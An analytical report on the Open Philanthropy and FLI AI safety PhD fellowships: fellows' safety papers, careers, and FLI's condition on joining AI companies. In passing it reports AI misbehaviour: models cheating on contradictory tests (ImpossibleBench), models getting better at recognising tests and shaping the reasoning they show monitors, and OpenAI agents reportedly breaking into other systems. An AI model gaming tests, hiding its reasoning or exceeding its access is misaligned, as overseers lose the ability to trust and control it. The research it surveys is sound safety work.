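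Searching titles for "safe" would not have worked better, because it would have returned Brown's 2021 paper *Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, in which "safe" means that the new strategy is guaranteed to do no worse than the old one.

### Safety papers by later fellows

At least nine other fellows led a safety paper within five years of their award. The table gives one for each.

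| Fellow | Funder and class | Paper | Venue | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | arXiv, 2023 | Other safety |
| Collin Burns | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* | ICLR 2023 | Interpretability |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | *AgentHarm* | ICLR 2025 | Other safety |
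| Lauro Langosco | Open Philanthropy, 2022 | *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | ICML 2022 | Reliability |
| Usman Anwar | Both, 2022 | *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* | TMLR, 2024 | Other safety |
| Zhijing Jin | Both, 2022 | *When to Make Exceptions* | NeurIPS 2022 | Other safety |
| Stephen Casper | FLI, 2022 | *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | TMLR, 2023 | Reward learning |
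| Erik Jones | FLI, 2022 | *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* | ICML 2023 | Reliability |
| Alexander Pan | FLI, 2022 | *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* | ICML 2023 | Reward learning |

With Raghunathan, that makes ten of the 51 fellows. The true number is almost certainly higher, so this count cannot be compared with the figures for the 2018 class. These papers are easy to find because they are about safety, and the same search would miss a fellow's papers on other topics, such as faster training.

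Seven of the nine fellows were among the 14 people the two funders chose in 2022. By then, FLI required its fellows to research existential safety, and most of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows already described their work in terms of alignment. Six of the nine papers appeared at the three leading machine learning conferences, and two appeared in TMLR, a machine learning journal that began publishing in 2022.

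### FLI's own list

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 15 results from its fellows. The next table compares them with the 14 papers by the 2018 fellows. The comparison is loose because FLI includes papers on which a fellow was not the first author.

| | 2018 fellows | FLI's list |
|---|---|---|
| **Venue** | | |
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11 | 2 |
| TMLR | 0 | 0 |
| Language conferences (ACL, EMNLP, COLM) | 0 | 5 |
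| Other conferences and journals | 2 | 1 |
| Workshops | 1 | 3 |
| arXiv only | 0 | 4 |
| Forum posts | 0 | 0 |
| **Topic** | | |
| Reward learning | 0 | 1 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 0 | 2 |
| Other safety | 0 | 4 |
| Not safety | 10 | 3 |

Twelve of FLI's 15 entries count as safety research here, although several were close decisions. The other three are about political bias in language models, content moderation in different countries, and whether models endorse limits on human rights. Someone who regards a model's political values as a safety problem would count at least two of these as safety research too. Two papers on whether AI agents cooperate are classed as "other safety". One of them, *Cooperate or Collapse*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2024 and would also have suited the Cooperative AI Foundation.

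The list poorly represents the work of FLI's fellows as a group. Eleven of its 15 papers come from Zhijing Jin's laboratory, and the other four are by Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen, Usman Anwar and Yawen Duan. The remaining ten fellows have no entries, though Jones and Pan both led papers at ICML in 2023. Only three of the 15 papers have a fellow as first author, two by Casper and one by Jin.

At least one of the publication venues on FLI's list is also out of date. FLI lists the survey of learning from human feedback as an arXiv preprint, but TMLR published it later in 2023.

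### Raghunathan's guarantees against attack

Raghunathan's best-known early paper, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), is a good example of the work Open Philanthropy was funding in 2018. Researchers kept proposing ways to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and other researchers kept defeating them. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang aimed to end this cycle with a proof of robustness, which would also cover attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

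Suppose *f*(*x*) is a wrong label's score for image *x* minus the right label's score. The classifier prefers the right label when *f*(*x*) is negative, so an attacker wants to push it above zero. If the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, then for any altered image *x*′

*f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*) + ε*B*

where *B* is a limit on how steeply the score can rise. If the right-hand side is below zero for every wrong label, no attack of that size can succeed.

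*B* is hard to find because an exact answer could require checking every combination of pixel changes and active neurons, which is impractical for all but very small networks. The three researchers replaced this search with a semidefinite relaxation, an easier problem whose answer may be larger than the true one but never smaller, so it is always a valid limit. They could also calculate how this limit changed as they adjusted the network, so they trained the network to classify images well while keeping *B* small.

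Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They proved that no attack could cause more than 35% errors if it changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee was modest, since it covered a network with a single hidden layer on one of the easiest tasks in the field. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, which appeared at NeurIPS later in 2018, extended the approach to deeper networks and to networks trained without the guarantee in mind.

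Raghunathan and colleagues submitted the first paper in January 2018, about four months before Open Philanthropy announced the award. The paper helped make her a strong candidate, and it can't be credited to the fellowship.

### A test of what models know

Two Open Philanthropy fellows worked on what became one of the most widely used tests of language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the test, usually called MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Most models at the time did little better than guessing. According to the paper, the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, beat chance by almost 20 percentage points, which is a score of just under 45% because each question has four options.

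Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models performed unevenly across subjects. They scored near chance on some socially important ones, including law and morality, and their confidence often did not match their accuracy. By the end of 2024, leading models were scoring about 90% on the same test, and developers have had to find harder ones.

MMLU is hard to classify. It tests calibration, which Open Philanthropy counted as reliability research, and people who worry about dangerous capabilities need ways to measure capabilities. But many companies used the score as a target for making their models more capable. The main result is about how much models know, so "not safety" seems the better label. Hendrycks still counts as having led a safety paper because of his later survey of catastrophic risks.

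Hendrycks, Pan and other researchers later examined this problem in *Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* (NeurIPS 2024). They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by making its model bigger.

### Wrong goals and hidden knowledge

Langosco and colleagues studied a failure in which an AI system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran skilfully past it to the end.

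The reward had been correct throughout, but the agent had never needed to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", and it learned the second. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This fix helps only if the designers have noticed the ambiguity, and nobody can list every such ambiguity for a system that runs a company's computer network.

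*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper that Open Philanthropy recommended to applicants, had argued that something like this could happen. Langosco and colleagues supported the broader worry with a simple demonstration that anyone could reproduce. They had posted an early version in 2021, so this paper too mostly predates its author's fellowship.

Burns and colleagues studied how to tell whether a language model's answer is true when people can't check it. A model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes, and a model trained to please them may learn to give answers that only look right. Burns and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

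They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's activity on each statement and produce the probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that the statement was true. The probe never saw a correct answer. Its training minimised

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that assigned 50% to every statement would minimize this term. The second term prevents that, because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

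Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the researchers prompted the models to give wrong answers, a promising result for detecting dishonest AI.

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that things other than truth also satisfy the two terms. If a passage includes someone's opinion, "she would say yes" and "she would say no" are also opposites. In their experiments, the probe sometimes tracked such an opinion instead of the truth. Researchers still look for signs of honesty inside models, but agreement between two probabilities isn't enough to show that they have found them.

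Burns was an incoming PhD student when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021, and the paper came out in late 2022. Of the papers described here, it is the most likely to be a product of the fellowship years. But he had already told Open Philanthropy that he was excited about using language to interpret and control models, so the paper was not a change of direction.

### The limits of learning from human feedback

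Casper and colleagues surveyed the problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies used to turn early language models into helpful assistants. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer.

The survey describes problems at each of these steps. The people can be careless, can disagree with each other, and can miss errors in work that is too hard for them to judge. The second model compresses many people's preferences into one score and may score unfamiliar cases wrongly. The first model can then learn to give answers that score highly without being good. Casper and colleagues separated the problems that a better version of the method might solve from those that need a different method. People's inability to judge superhuman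 work is in the second group, since paying them more won't help.

Chen and Anwar, two other 2022 fellows, were co-authors. In 2024 Anwar led an even broader review of language model safety, which set out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. Neither paper reports a new experiment. Reviews like these are useful mainly to people choosing what to work on. FLI wanted analysis of which problems matter, so it should be pleased with both.

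### The research Janner did instead

Michael Janner's publications are an example of what Carey was worried about. He joined Open Philanthropy's first class as an incoming student interested in machines that solve problems as flexibly as people do, and made excellent progress toward building them. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), Janner, Du and colleagues adapted the technique behind image generators to planning. An image generator starts with random noise and cleans it up until a picture emerges. Their system did the same with a whole sequence of states and actions, so it could work out the beginning and end of a plan together.

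The researchers could also steer the finished system towards a new goal without retraining it, and it did well on tasks that required long-term planning. This research is useful, but it makes AI agents more competent without making them more likely to pursue the goals their designers intend, so FLI would have excluded it by default.

Janner came closer to safety with *Lyapunov Density Models*, also from 2022, which is about keeping a controller within the conditions it was trained on. He was the fourth of its six authors.

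### Who changed direction

Chris Maddison's record looks the most like the change Open Philanthropy hoped for. In 2018 he was working on mathematical tools for inference and optimisation. By 2023 he had co-authored *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, in which one language model imitates the software tools another uses, so that researchers can look for dangerous mistakes without causing real harm. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and a workshop paper on agents that fail to act on their knowledge of risks followed in 2025.

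The change was limited and came late. Of the 22 entries ML Anthology has for Maddison from 2023 onwards, only three are clearly about the risks of AI, and they cover these two projects. He was the eighth of nine authors on the first. By then many machine learning researchers who had never held a safety fellowship were becoming interested in language models that act on their own.

Open Philanthropy described Peter Henderson, of the 2020 class, as working on robust decision-making, with other interests in law and government. In 2025 he co-authored a preprint with Hendrycks on testing biological AI models for dangerous capabilities.

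Other fellows stayed in safety but moved to newer systems. Andriushchenko went from the robustness of image models to *AgentHarm*, a benchmark for AI agents. Raghunathan, who now has her own research group, made a similar move. In *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 ICLR paper, she and two colleagues gave language models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, so its pass rate directly measured how often it cheated. Raghunathan is the clearest success in the first class, but she is not purely a safety researcher, since her group also does a lot of general machine learning research, including work on scaling laws.

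The evidence that fellows moved away from safety research is weaker. Berkenkamp wrote about safe reinforcement learning before the award, and much of his work since 2022 has been on general optimisation methods. But dblp also lists a 2024 preprint on safe optimisation, so he has not abandoned the subject.

Fellows in the 2022 class were often already working on safety when they received the award. Gleave, for example, lists three workshop papers, from 2018, 2020 and 2021, all on how AI systems learn goals or how people can understand the goals those systems have learned. He had settled on safety at least four years before Open Philanthropy's award, and he finished his PhD in the year he received it.

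Catherine Olsson had told Carey to think of the fellowship as a community, and the fellows did work together. Burns helped with MMLU before he became a fellow. Raghunathan co-wrote Jones's 2023 paper, and dblp's *Dan Hendrycks* page lists joint papers with Pan, Andriushchenko and Gleave. Ordinary academic connections could explain most of this. Maddison, for example, wrote a paper with Dami Choi of the 2020 class and was one of her supervisors. None of these collaborations clearly shows that one fellow persuaded another to take up safety, although a conversation at a retreat would not appear in a bibliography.

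### What conference papers did for safety, and what they leave out

Machine learning conferences gave safety researchers a way to be taken seriously by people who did not share their fears. A reviewer for ICLR could judge Raghunathan's guarantee by checking the proof and the experiment, without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Langosco's agent running past the coin similarly turned an argument about future systems into something reviewers could test on a current one.

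Academic standing also helps a field train new researchers. Raghunathan's work won Stanford's Arthur Samuel prize for the best thesis, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan*, and her students now lead safety papers. A student who had posted the same ideas only on a forum would have found it much harder to become a professor. Other funders also noticed her work. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* places her later project on reliable machine learning under AI safety and security.

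The drawback is that conferences favour some types of safety work over others. Hendrycks, for example, put his measurements through peer review at conferences, but mostly not his arguments about where AI is heading. From 2023 to 2025 he was the first author of five works listed in dblp, all as preprints, including *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the survey of catastrophic risks and *Superintelligence Strategy*. In the same years he co-authored numerous papers at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, many of which introduced a benchmark or a training method.

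One exception is a survey of AI deception that he helped write, which appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Patterns*. Conference reviewers did not necessarily reject the preprints, since authors may prefer a preprint when they want to reach policymakers quickly. Still, the pattern fits Benson-Tilsen's worry about academic incentives.

Forum posts are the most obvious gap in the counts. The table shows zeros for them because bibliographies do not index forums and FLI listed none, but fellows may well have written important ones. Open Philanthropy took such writing seriously enough to refer applicants to posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. These included an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI and an experiment on whether honesty carries over to new situations. The rule used here gives no credit to a fellow who wrote an equally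 useful post, or to one whose best safety work stayed inside a company.

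## Where the fellows went after the fellowship

Four of the seven members of Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows now work at universities. Of the other three, two took jobs at OpenAI and one at the engineering company Bosch. Three of the seven now work at least partly on AI safety, the same three who were doing so when Open Philanthropy chose them in 2018.

### Who is in the count

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have funded 51 people between them, including five who held both awards. FLI had not named a 2026 class by August 2026. This section leaves out the Cooperative AI Foundation's 30 fellows because its first class dates from 2025, and few of them can have finished a PhD and taken a job since then.

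The count below covers ten of the 51.

| Class | Funder | Fellows | In the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | 8 | 0 |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | 10 | 1 |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, FLI or both | 14 | 2 |
| 2023 | FLI | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | FLI | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | FLI | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 51 | 10 |

The other 41 include some of the best-known fellows, such as Dan Hendrycks, Aidan Gomez, Ethan Perez and Collin Burns. Many probably have jobs that are easy to trace, so their absence doesn't mean they disappeared or left the field.

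Percentages make sense only for the 2018 class, because it is the only complete one. The count includes three later fellows (Dami Choi, Adam Gleave and Zhijing Jin) because they hold publicly visible posts, and people with such posts are likely to be doing better than average.

FLI's list of fellows gives a university for everyone, without dates, and a job title only for Jin, so it does not show where most of them went after the fellowship. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, for example, are listed under Berkeley, where both were about to start PhDs in 2022. They may still be there, since five years of funding from 2022 would last until 2027, or FLI may never have updated their entries.

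### Sector and subject

Each person gets two codes, because someone can do safety research at a company or unrelated research at a university. The first code is the type of employer. The second is whether safety is the person's main work, part of it, or not part of it, based on how they or their employer describe the work. This section uses Open Philanthropy's broad definition of "safety", not FLI's narrower one.

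| Fellow | Class | Position | Last confirmed | Sector | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | August 2026 | University | Part |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Lecturer, Princeton | July 2026 | University | Part |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Assistant professor, Toronto | November 2026 | University | Neither |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | Postdoc, UC San Francisco | July 2026 | University | Neither |
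| Noam Brown | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | September 2026 | Frontier AI company | Neither |
| Michael Janner | 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI | April 2025 | Frontier AI company | Neither |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch | April 2024 | Other company | Part |
| Dami Choi | 2020 | Technical staff, Transluce | November 2026 | Non-profit | Probably main |
| Adam Gleave | 2022 | Chief executive, FAR.AI | December 2025 | Non-profit | Main |
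| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Assistant professor, Toronto | August 2026 | University | At least part |

In the 2018 class, 57% hold university posts and 43% work at companies, assuming Janner and Berkenkamp have not changed jobs since their entries were written more than a year ago. If both have since moved to universities, the university share is 86% and Brown is the only one still at a company.

Raghunathan, Fong and Jin, three of the ten fellows, hold university posts and work on safety. Berkenkamp is the only one known to have done safety research at a company, and his work on machines that learn safely is only distantly related to preventing an AI catastrophe. Gleave and Choi work at non-profits.

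None of the ten fellows clearly left AI safety. Four work on something else, but they already did when they won the award. In the 2018 class of seven, the three who still do some safety work are the same three whose biographies fitted Open Philanthropy's suggested categories. If where the fellows started had no bearing on which three ended up in safety, the chance of this match would be 1 in 35.

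The result is a little less certain than that calculation makes it look, because the class has only seven people and several of the codes are judgement calls. Still, the result fits the pattern Ryan Carey warned about in 2020.

### The university posts

Of the five fellows in university posts, Raghunathan, Maddison and Jin are assistant professors, who normally run their own groups and supervise PhD students. Fong's job is mainly teaching, and Gauthier's is a postdoc, a temporary research position.

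Raghunathan finished her PhD at Stanford in 2021 and was a postdoc at Berkeley before Carnegie Mellon hired her. Her current research broadens the subject of her thesis. According to Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?*, she studies how AI systems can become less reliable in practice while their benchmark scores improve, and how to monitor them as conditions change.

Her code is "part" because her group works on a range of topics. Schmidt Sciences, which funds her, lists eleven papers from 2023 and 2024. Two are about attacks on AI systems, including one about attacks on agents that handle both images and text. Several others deal with reliability when conditions change or training data contain errors, and the rest include papers on filtering training data and improving the numerical representations that language models produce. The examples in her project description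 are self-driving cars that meet unexpected construction zones and medical predictions that fail when a hospital changes its equipment.

Fong joined Princeton's teaching faculty in 2021, a year after finishing her doctorate at Oxford. According to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*, she teaches introductory courses and researches how to explain AI models after training, design models that are easier to interpret, and find and correct models' failures. This research is close to what she was doing in 2018.

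Jin was a doctoral student in Germany and Switzerland when she won both awards in 2022, and she now has her own laboratory at Toronto. Most of the laboratory's papers on FLI's list count as safety research, but FLI chose them to highlight its fellows' safety work, so we can't infer from them how much of the laboratory's time goes to safety. They do suggest that Jin is already bringing other people into the field.

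Maddison is also at Toronto. He wants to understand how the structure of real-world data affects the abilities AI systems acquire in training, and to build AI for medicine and biology, where data are scarcer than text. His code is "neither" because he does not describe safety as one of his research aims. Someone who gave more weight to the two projects on AI risks he has co-authored since 2023 could reasonably change it to "part".

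His sector is a little uncertain as well. In March 2026 the University of Toronto listed him as on leave. *Chris J. Maddison*, a biography online in June, also lists a research post at DeepMind, but his home page in November does not. He may have spent the leave there, or the biography may be old, since he was already working at DeepMind alongside his doctorate in 2018. He currently lists his professorship first.

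Gauthier is the clearest example of a fellow whose plans for the fellowship did not lead to a career in safety. When he won it, he wrote that he and Open Philanthropy would work together to support "more interpretable, robust systems for language understanding" and discussion of AI's short- and long-term risks.

From 2018 to 2022 he was first author of six papers, on subjects such as how children learn words and whether brain recordings reveal what a person understands. None was clearly about safety. The closest to Open Philanthropy's interests was SyntaxGym, an online tool for testing what language models have learned about grammar. With the 14 papers by his classmates, the total is 20, four of them on a topic that Open Philanthropy had suggested.

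He joined a neuroscience laboratory in San Francisco in September 2023. That year he and his former adviser published a model of how listeners recognise words, and compared it with electrical activity recorded from the scalps of people listening to a story. The brain's response differed for words that took more than about 150 milliseconds of sound to identify. He studies the human brain, though AI models are among his tools.

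### The company posts

Brown has studied how to reason about other players throughout his career. After his poker research, he went to Meta, where he and his colleagues built CICERO, the first AI to reach human level at Diplomacy, a strategy game that depends on negotiation. He then moved to OpenAI. In September 2025, he listed his research subjects as multi-step reasoning, multi-agent AI, and self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself.

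A year later, Patel (2026) interviewed Brown in *Noam Brown* about large teams of AI agents and how developers can tell whether models are aligned before AI starts to automate AI research. The interview was prompted by a run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, a Chinese account of the interview, Brown gave the use of many agents at most 10% of the credit for the solution and attributed the rest mainly to a very capable underlying model.

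He thought models were getting better at recognising tests and at controlling the reasoning they show to people. In his view, monitoring that reasoning or confining models to isolated computers could give people more time to solve the alignment problem, but could not replace a solution. According to 许, he thought the models' values, rather than running many agents together, caused an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems.

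Brown evidently cares about the long-term effects of AI, but there is little public evidence that he has made them central to his research. His code is "neither" because he describes his job as work on reasoning and multi-agent systems. This code is less certain than Gauthier's, since a company researcher can do safety work that never appears in a biography.

Janner took a similar route with less publicity. He finished his PhD at Berkeley and went to OpenAI. In April 2025 he described his work there as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning can make a model safer or simply more capable, and he did not say which he was doing. His earlier research on planning was about capability, and nothing he has written about the job suggests that his focus has changed.

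Berkenkamp went to Bosch, where he was a research scientist in April 2024, and his interests hardly changed. Bosch's *Our People* describes him as using uncertainty to help AI systems make better decisions, including safer ones while they are still learning. A system that estimates how uncertain the outcome of each action is can avoid those that might be dangerous. This matters to Bosch, whose products include physical machines, because a robot that learns by trial and error can break something or hurt someone.

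Berkenkamp also co-authored a 2026 journal paper on safe optimisation, according to TU Darmstadt's *Alessandro Giacomo Bottero*. Its first author was a doctoral student working with Bosch's AI centre. The paper supports the subject code, but it is probably the published version of a 2024 preprint, so it does not confirm that Berkenkamp is still at Bosch.

### The non-profit posts

Gleave co-founded and runs the non-profit FAR.AI. Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave* describes FAR.AI's purpose as starting new alignment research agendas and helping them grow, which fits his view that the field is short of research leads. He previously worked at DeepMind. SCAI's *Adam Gleave* (2025), his biography for a Singapore conference on AI, mentions that he contributes to policy as well as research.

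Gleave has the strongest claim of the ten fellows to be working on safety full-time, though he had chosen the subject years before his award.

Choi may have changed direction. In 2020 she wanted to make the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret, and she had spent a year at Google on speeding it up. She is now at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Her classification here is based on what Transluce does, because Maddison, who co-supervised her, gives only her employer and job title. If she works on understanding AI systems, she has moved from a mixture of interests towards the one most relevant to safety.

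### Comparison with other AI PhDs

The fellows were unlikely to have typical careers. Open Philanthropy chose its fellows partly for academic excellence, which universities also look for in new professors. Companies want these people too, but those who can get a professorship have a choice that most graduates don't. FLI's fellows are also unusual because they must accept a condition about jobs at frontier AI companies.

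The usual source on where new AI PhDs go is the Taulbee Survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. Only three of the seven 2018 fellows (Raghunathan, Brown and Janner) were computer science students at universities there. Maddison and Fong studied at Oxford, Berkenkamp studied in Zurich, and Gauthier's PhD was in cognitive science. Because the survey records graduates' first jobs, it would have listed Raghunathan as a postdoc and missed Brown's later move to OpenAI. Three people, one at a university and two last known to be at OpenAI, are too few to give an industry share that can be meaningfully compared with the survey's figure.

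The jobs of Maddison's former students and postdocs give some idea of how strongly companies attract people with similar training. He lists six former PhD students, including Choi. Four went to companies (Huawei, Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines) and two to Transluce. His three former postdocs are at Microsoft AI, Facebook AI Research and Eurecat, a Spanish technology centre. None of the nine is listed with a university post, compared with at least four of the seven fellows in Maddison's own class. One professor's group is weak evidence, and students who wanted to be professors may have chosen other supervisors, but the contrast is consistent with Open Philanthropy's first class having been unusually academic.

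## Whether joining an AI company counts as success

Two of the seven members of Open Philanthropy's first class went to OpenAI, and the programme's published terms did not discourage this. Under the current terms of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a fellow who made the same move soon after finishing would owe half of their pay to charity. FLI considers such a move harmful even if the fellow joins a safety team. Others who worry about AI think a safety team at a leading company is one of the most useful places for a researcher to work.

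### What FLI's fellows agree to

Anyone who accepts a Vitalik Buterin fellowship must confirm that they know FLI's assessment that moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies, "even on a safety team", is "a net negative for humanity". The assessment covers companies that are racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong binding regulation of AI.

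Fellows of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) promise to donate half of their gross compensation each month if they take a job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of completing the fellowship. This includes half of any bonuses or stock options. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity.

The condition does not ban anyone from taking a job. Fellows confirm only that they are aware of the assessment, so someone who disagrees with it could honestly sign. The five companies are examples, and FLI does not explain who decides whether a sixth qualifies. A company that races but campaigns hard for binding rules would be exempt. This exemption is evidently hard to qualify for, since FLI lists Anthropic even though the company endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans.

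The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* sets the same condition, word for word, for postdoctoral researchers, who receive $80,000 a year. The published terms of its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* include no such condition. That is a little surprising, because a governance researcher who joined a company's policy team could influence regulation more than an engineer would.

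FLI probably introduced the condition after autumn 2023. *Welcome to Apply*, written that autumn by people involved in the fellowship, describes the terms for the 2024 class. It covers advisers, progress reports and workshops in detail but mentions no restriction on later jobs. The condition now appears with the details of the round that closed in November 2025. FLI has since named three fellows for 2026 (Joie Zhang, Lisa Thiergart and Yawen Duan), who are the most likely to have accepted it. No public source confirms that they did, or that FLI asked any earlier class to accept it.

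No fellow or applicant seems to have responded to the condition in public. Their silence is weak evidence that they approve of it, since applicants have little to gain from criticising a funder, and people who disliked the terms could have applied elsewhere.

### What the promise would cost

Suppose a company offers a fellow who has just graduated $250,000 in cash and $150,000 in stock a year. The fellow would have to donate half of that, or $200,000 a year, which is as much as FLI paid them in stipends over five years. People in the United States can deduct most charitable gifts from their taxable income, so the fellow would pay income tax mainly on the half they kept.

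FLI doesn't specify when the donations stop, so the table shows the total pre-tax pay a fellow would keep under two readings of the promise. The last column is for a fellow who avoids the promise by spending two years at a non-profit that pays $150,000.

| Years since the fellowship ended | Join at once, donate for as long as the job lasts | Join at once, donate for two years | Two years at a non-profit, then join |
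|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $600,000 | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| 5 | $1,000,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,500,000 |

If the donations never stop, a fellow who waited would need only six months at the company to catch up with one who joined at once. In that case, the condition may delay moves to companies more than it prevents them. If the donations last only two years, a fellow does slightly better by joining at once.

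Under the promise, the company job would also still pay more than the non-profit one, at $200,000 a year against $150,000. The promise would deter someone who wanted to get rich more than someone who sincerely believed that the job was the best way to make AI safe. That second person might even like the promise, because $200,000 a year would cover the stipends of five more PhD students.

The promise is harder to keep when a fellow is paid in stock. Employees of private companies often cannot sell their shares or transfer their options, and FLI does not explain how a fellow would donate half of them every month.

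### The argument against taking the job

FLI's stated reason is that it wants a community of existential safety researchers that is "free from financial conflicts of interest". It has not published a longer defence, but a strong one can be made.

A safety researcher who holds $1 million in company stock might have to interpret a test result that could justify delaying a product by six months. Even an honest researcher might find the reassuring interpretation a little more convincing because of the stock. If most of the people who understand such tests are in the same position, governments will struggle to find an expert with no financial stake in the answer.

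Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid becoming biased in the company's favour in what he thought and said. He also didn't want to signal approval of its plans. An employee with stock has the same financial interest as an investor, and works among colleagues who share it.

His worry about approval leads to the second part of the argument, that a respected safety team makes a company more attractive to everyone else. Fortune (2024) suggested that doubts about OpenAI's safety culture might be helping Anthropic recruit AI researchers. If so, a safety researcher who joins Anthropic may help it hire engineers who make its models more capable. A PhD fellow with well-known alignment papers has the kind of reputation that would help with recruiting.

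The work can also speed up AI development directly. Safety researchers helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly to get AI systems to do what people want. The method, which Stephen Casper and other FLI fellows later criticised, helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people would use. Someone who believes that the race itself is the main danger could reasonably count that as a major harm.

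FLI's condition is a poor remedy for conflicts of interest. A fellow who gives away half of their stock still has a financial stake in the company. They would be less biased if they gave away all the stock and kept all the salary, which would cost them $50,000 a year less than FLI's condition under the figures above. The condition makes more sense as a way to discourage fellows from joining AI companies, or to make them compensate for the harm FLI expects.

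### The argument for taking the job

AI companies have the models and most of the computing power, and they make the final decision about what to release. If a model behaves deceptively in training, the company's staff will be the first people who can notice, and they may be the only ones who can act before release. A professor might find the same problem a year later, in a published model that millions of people are already using.

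On this view, refusing to work at these companies does not stop them from building the same systems, and it leaves the safety jobs to less careful people. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's lead safety researchers, acted on a similar belief. In May 2024 he resigned, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He could have gone to a university, but Fortune reported that he joined Anthropic to continue the same research. His work there included scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check) and using AI to automate alignment research.

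Leike's move also gives company researchers some leverage that outsiders lack, because a company that neglects safety may lose safety staff to a competitor, along with some of its reputation. FLI would answer that both companies are on its list, so such departures only move talent from one company in the race to another.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, has made a similar argument about money. He and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn said his policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused, and those investors would probably not have given their profits to safety. He acknowledged that investors who cared about safety might have helped the company recruit early on, but he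 was not sure.

Under FLI's condition, a fellow at Anthropic would do what Tallinn did on a smaller scale, taking part in the race and giving away much of the proceeds. Tallinn thought this could be a reasonable trade, whereas FLI considers joining the company a net negative. The two positions are compatible if working at a company does more harm than investing in it, or if the donations make up for the harm. FLI has not said whether it believes either.

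### Do safety teams slow the race or speed it up?

Most of the disagreement depends on what a company would do without its safety researchers. If one fellow turns down a job, the company will usually hire the next candidate. That reduces both the harm FLI attributes to the fellow and the benefit, because the company would have got nearly the same reputation and safety work from someone else. So any one decision may have little effect either way, unless the fellow is much better than the replacement.

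FLI could reply that it is trying to change what a whole community does, because losing one researcher would make no difference to Google DeepMind but losing every serious safety researcher would. Tallinn accepted as fair a similar criticism of his investment, that he should consider what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same policy. However, FLI's PhD programme has chosen about three people a year, so the condition could affect the labour market only if many other people and funders adopted the same norm. Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Cooperative AI Foundation is known to have done so.

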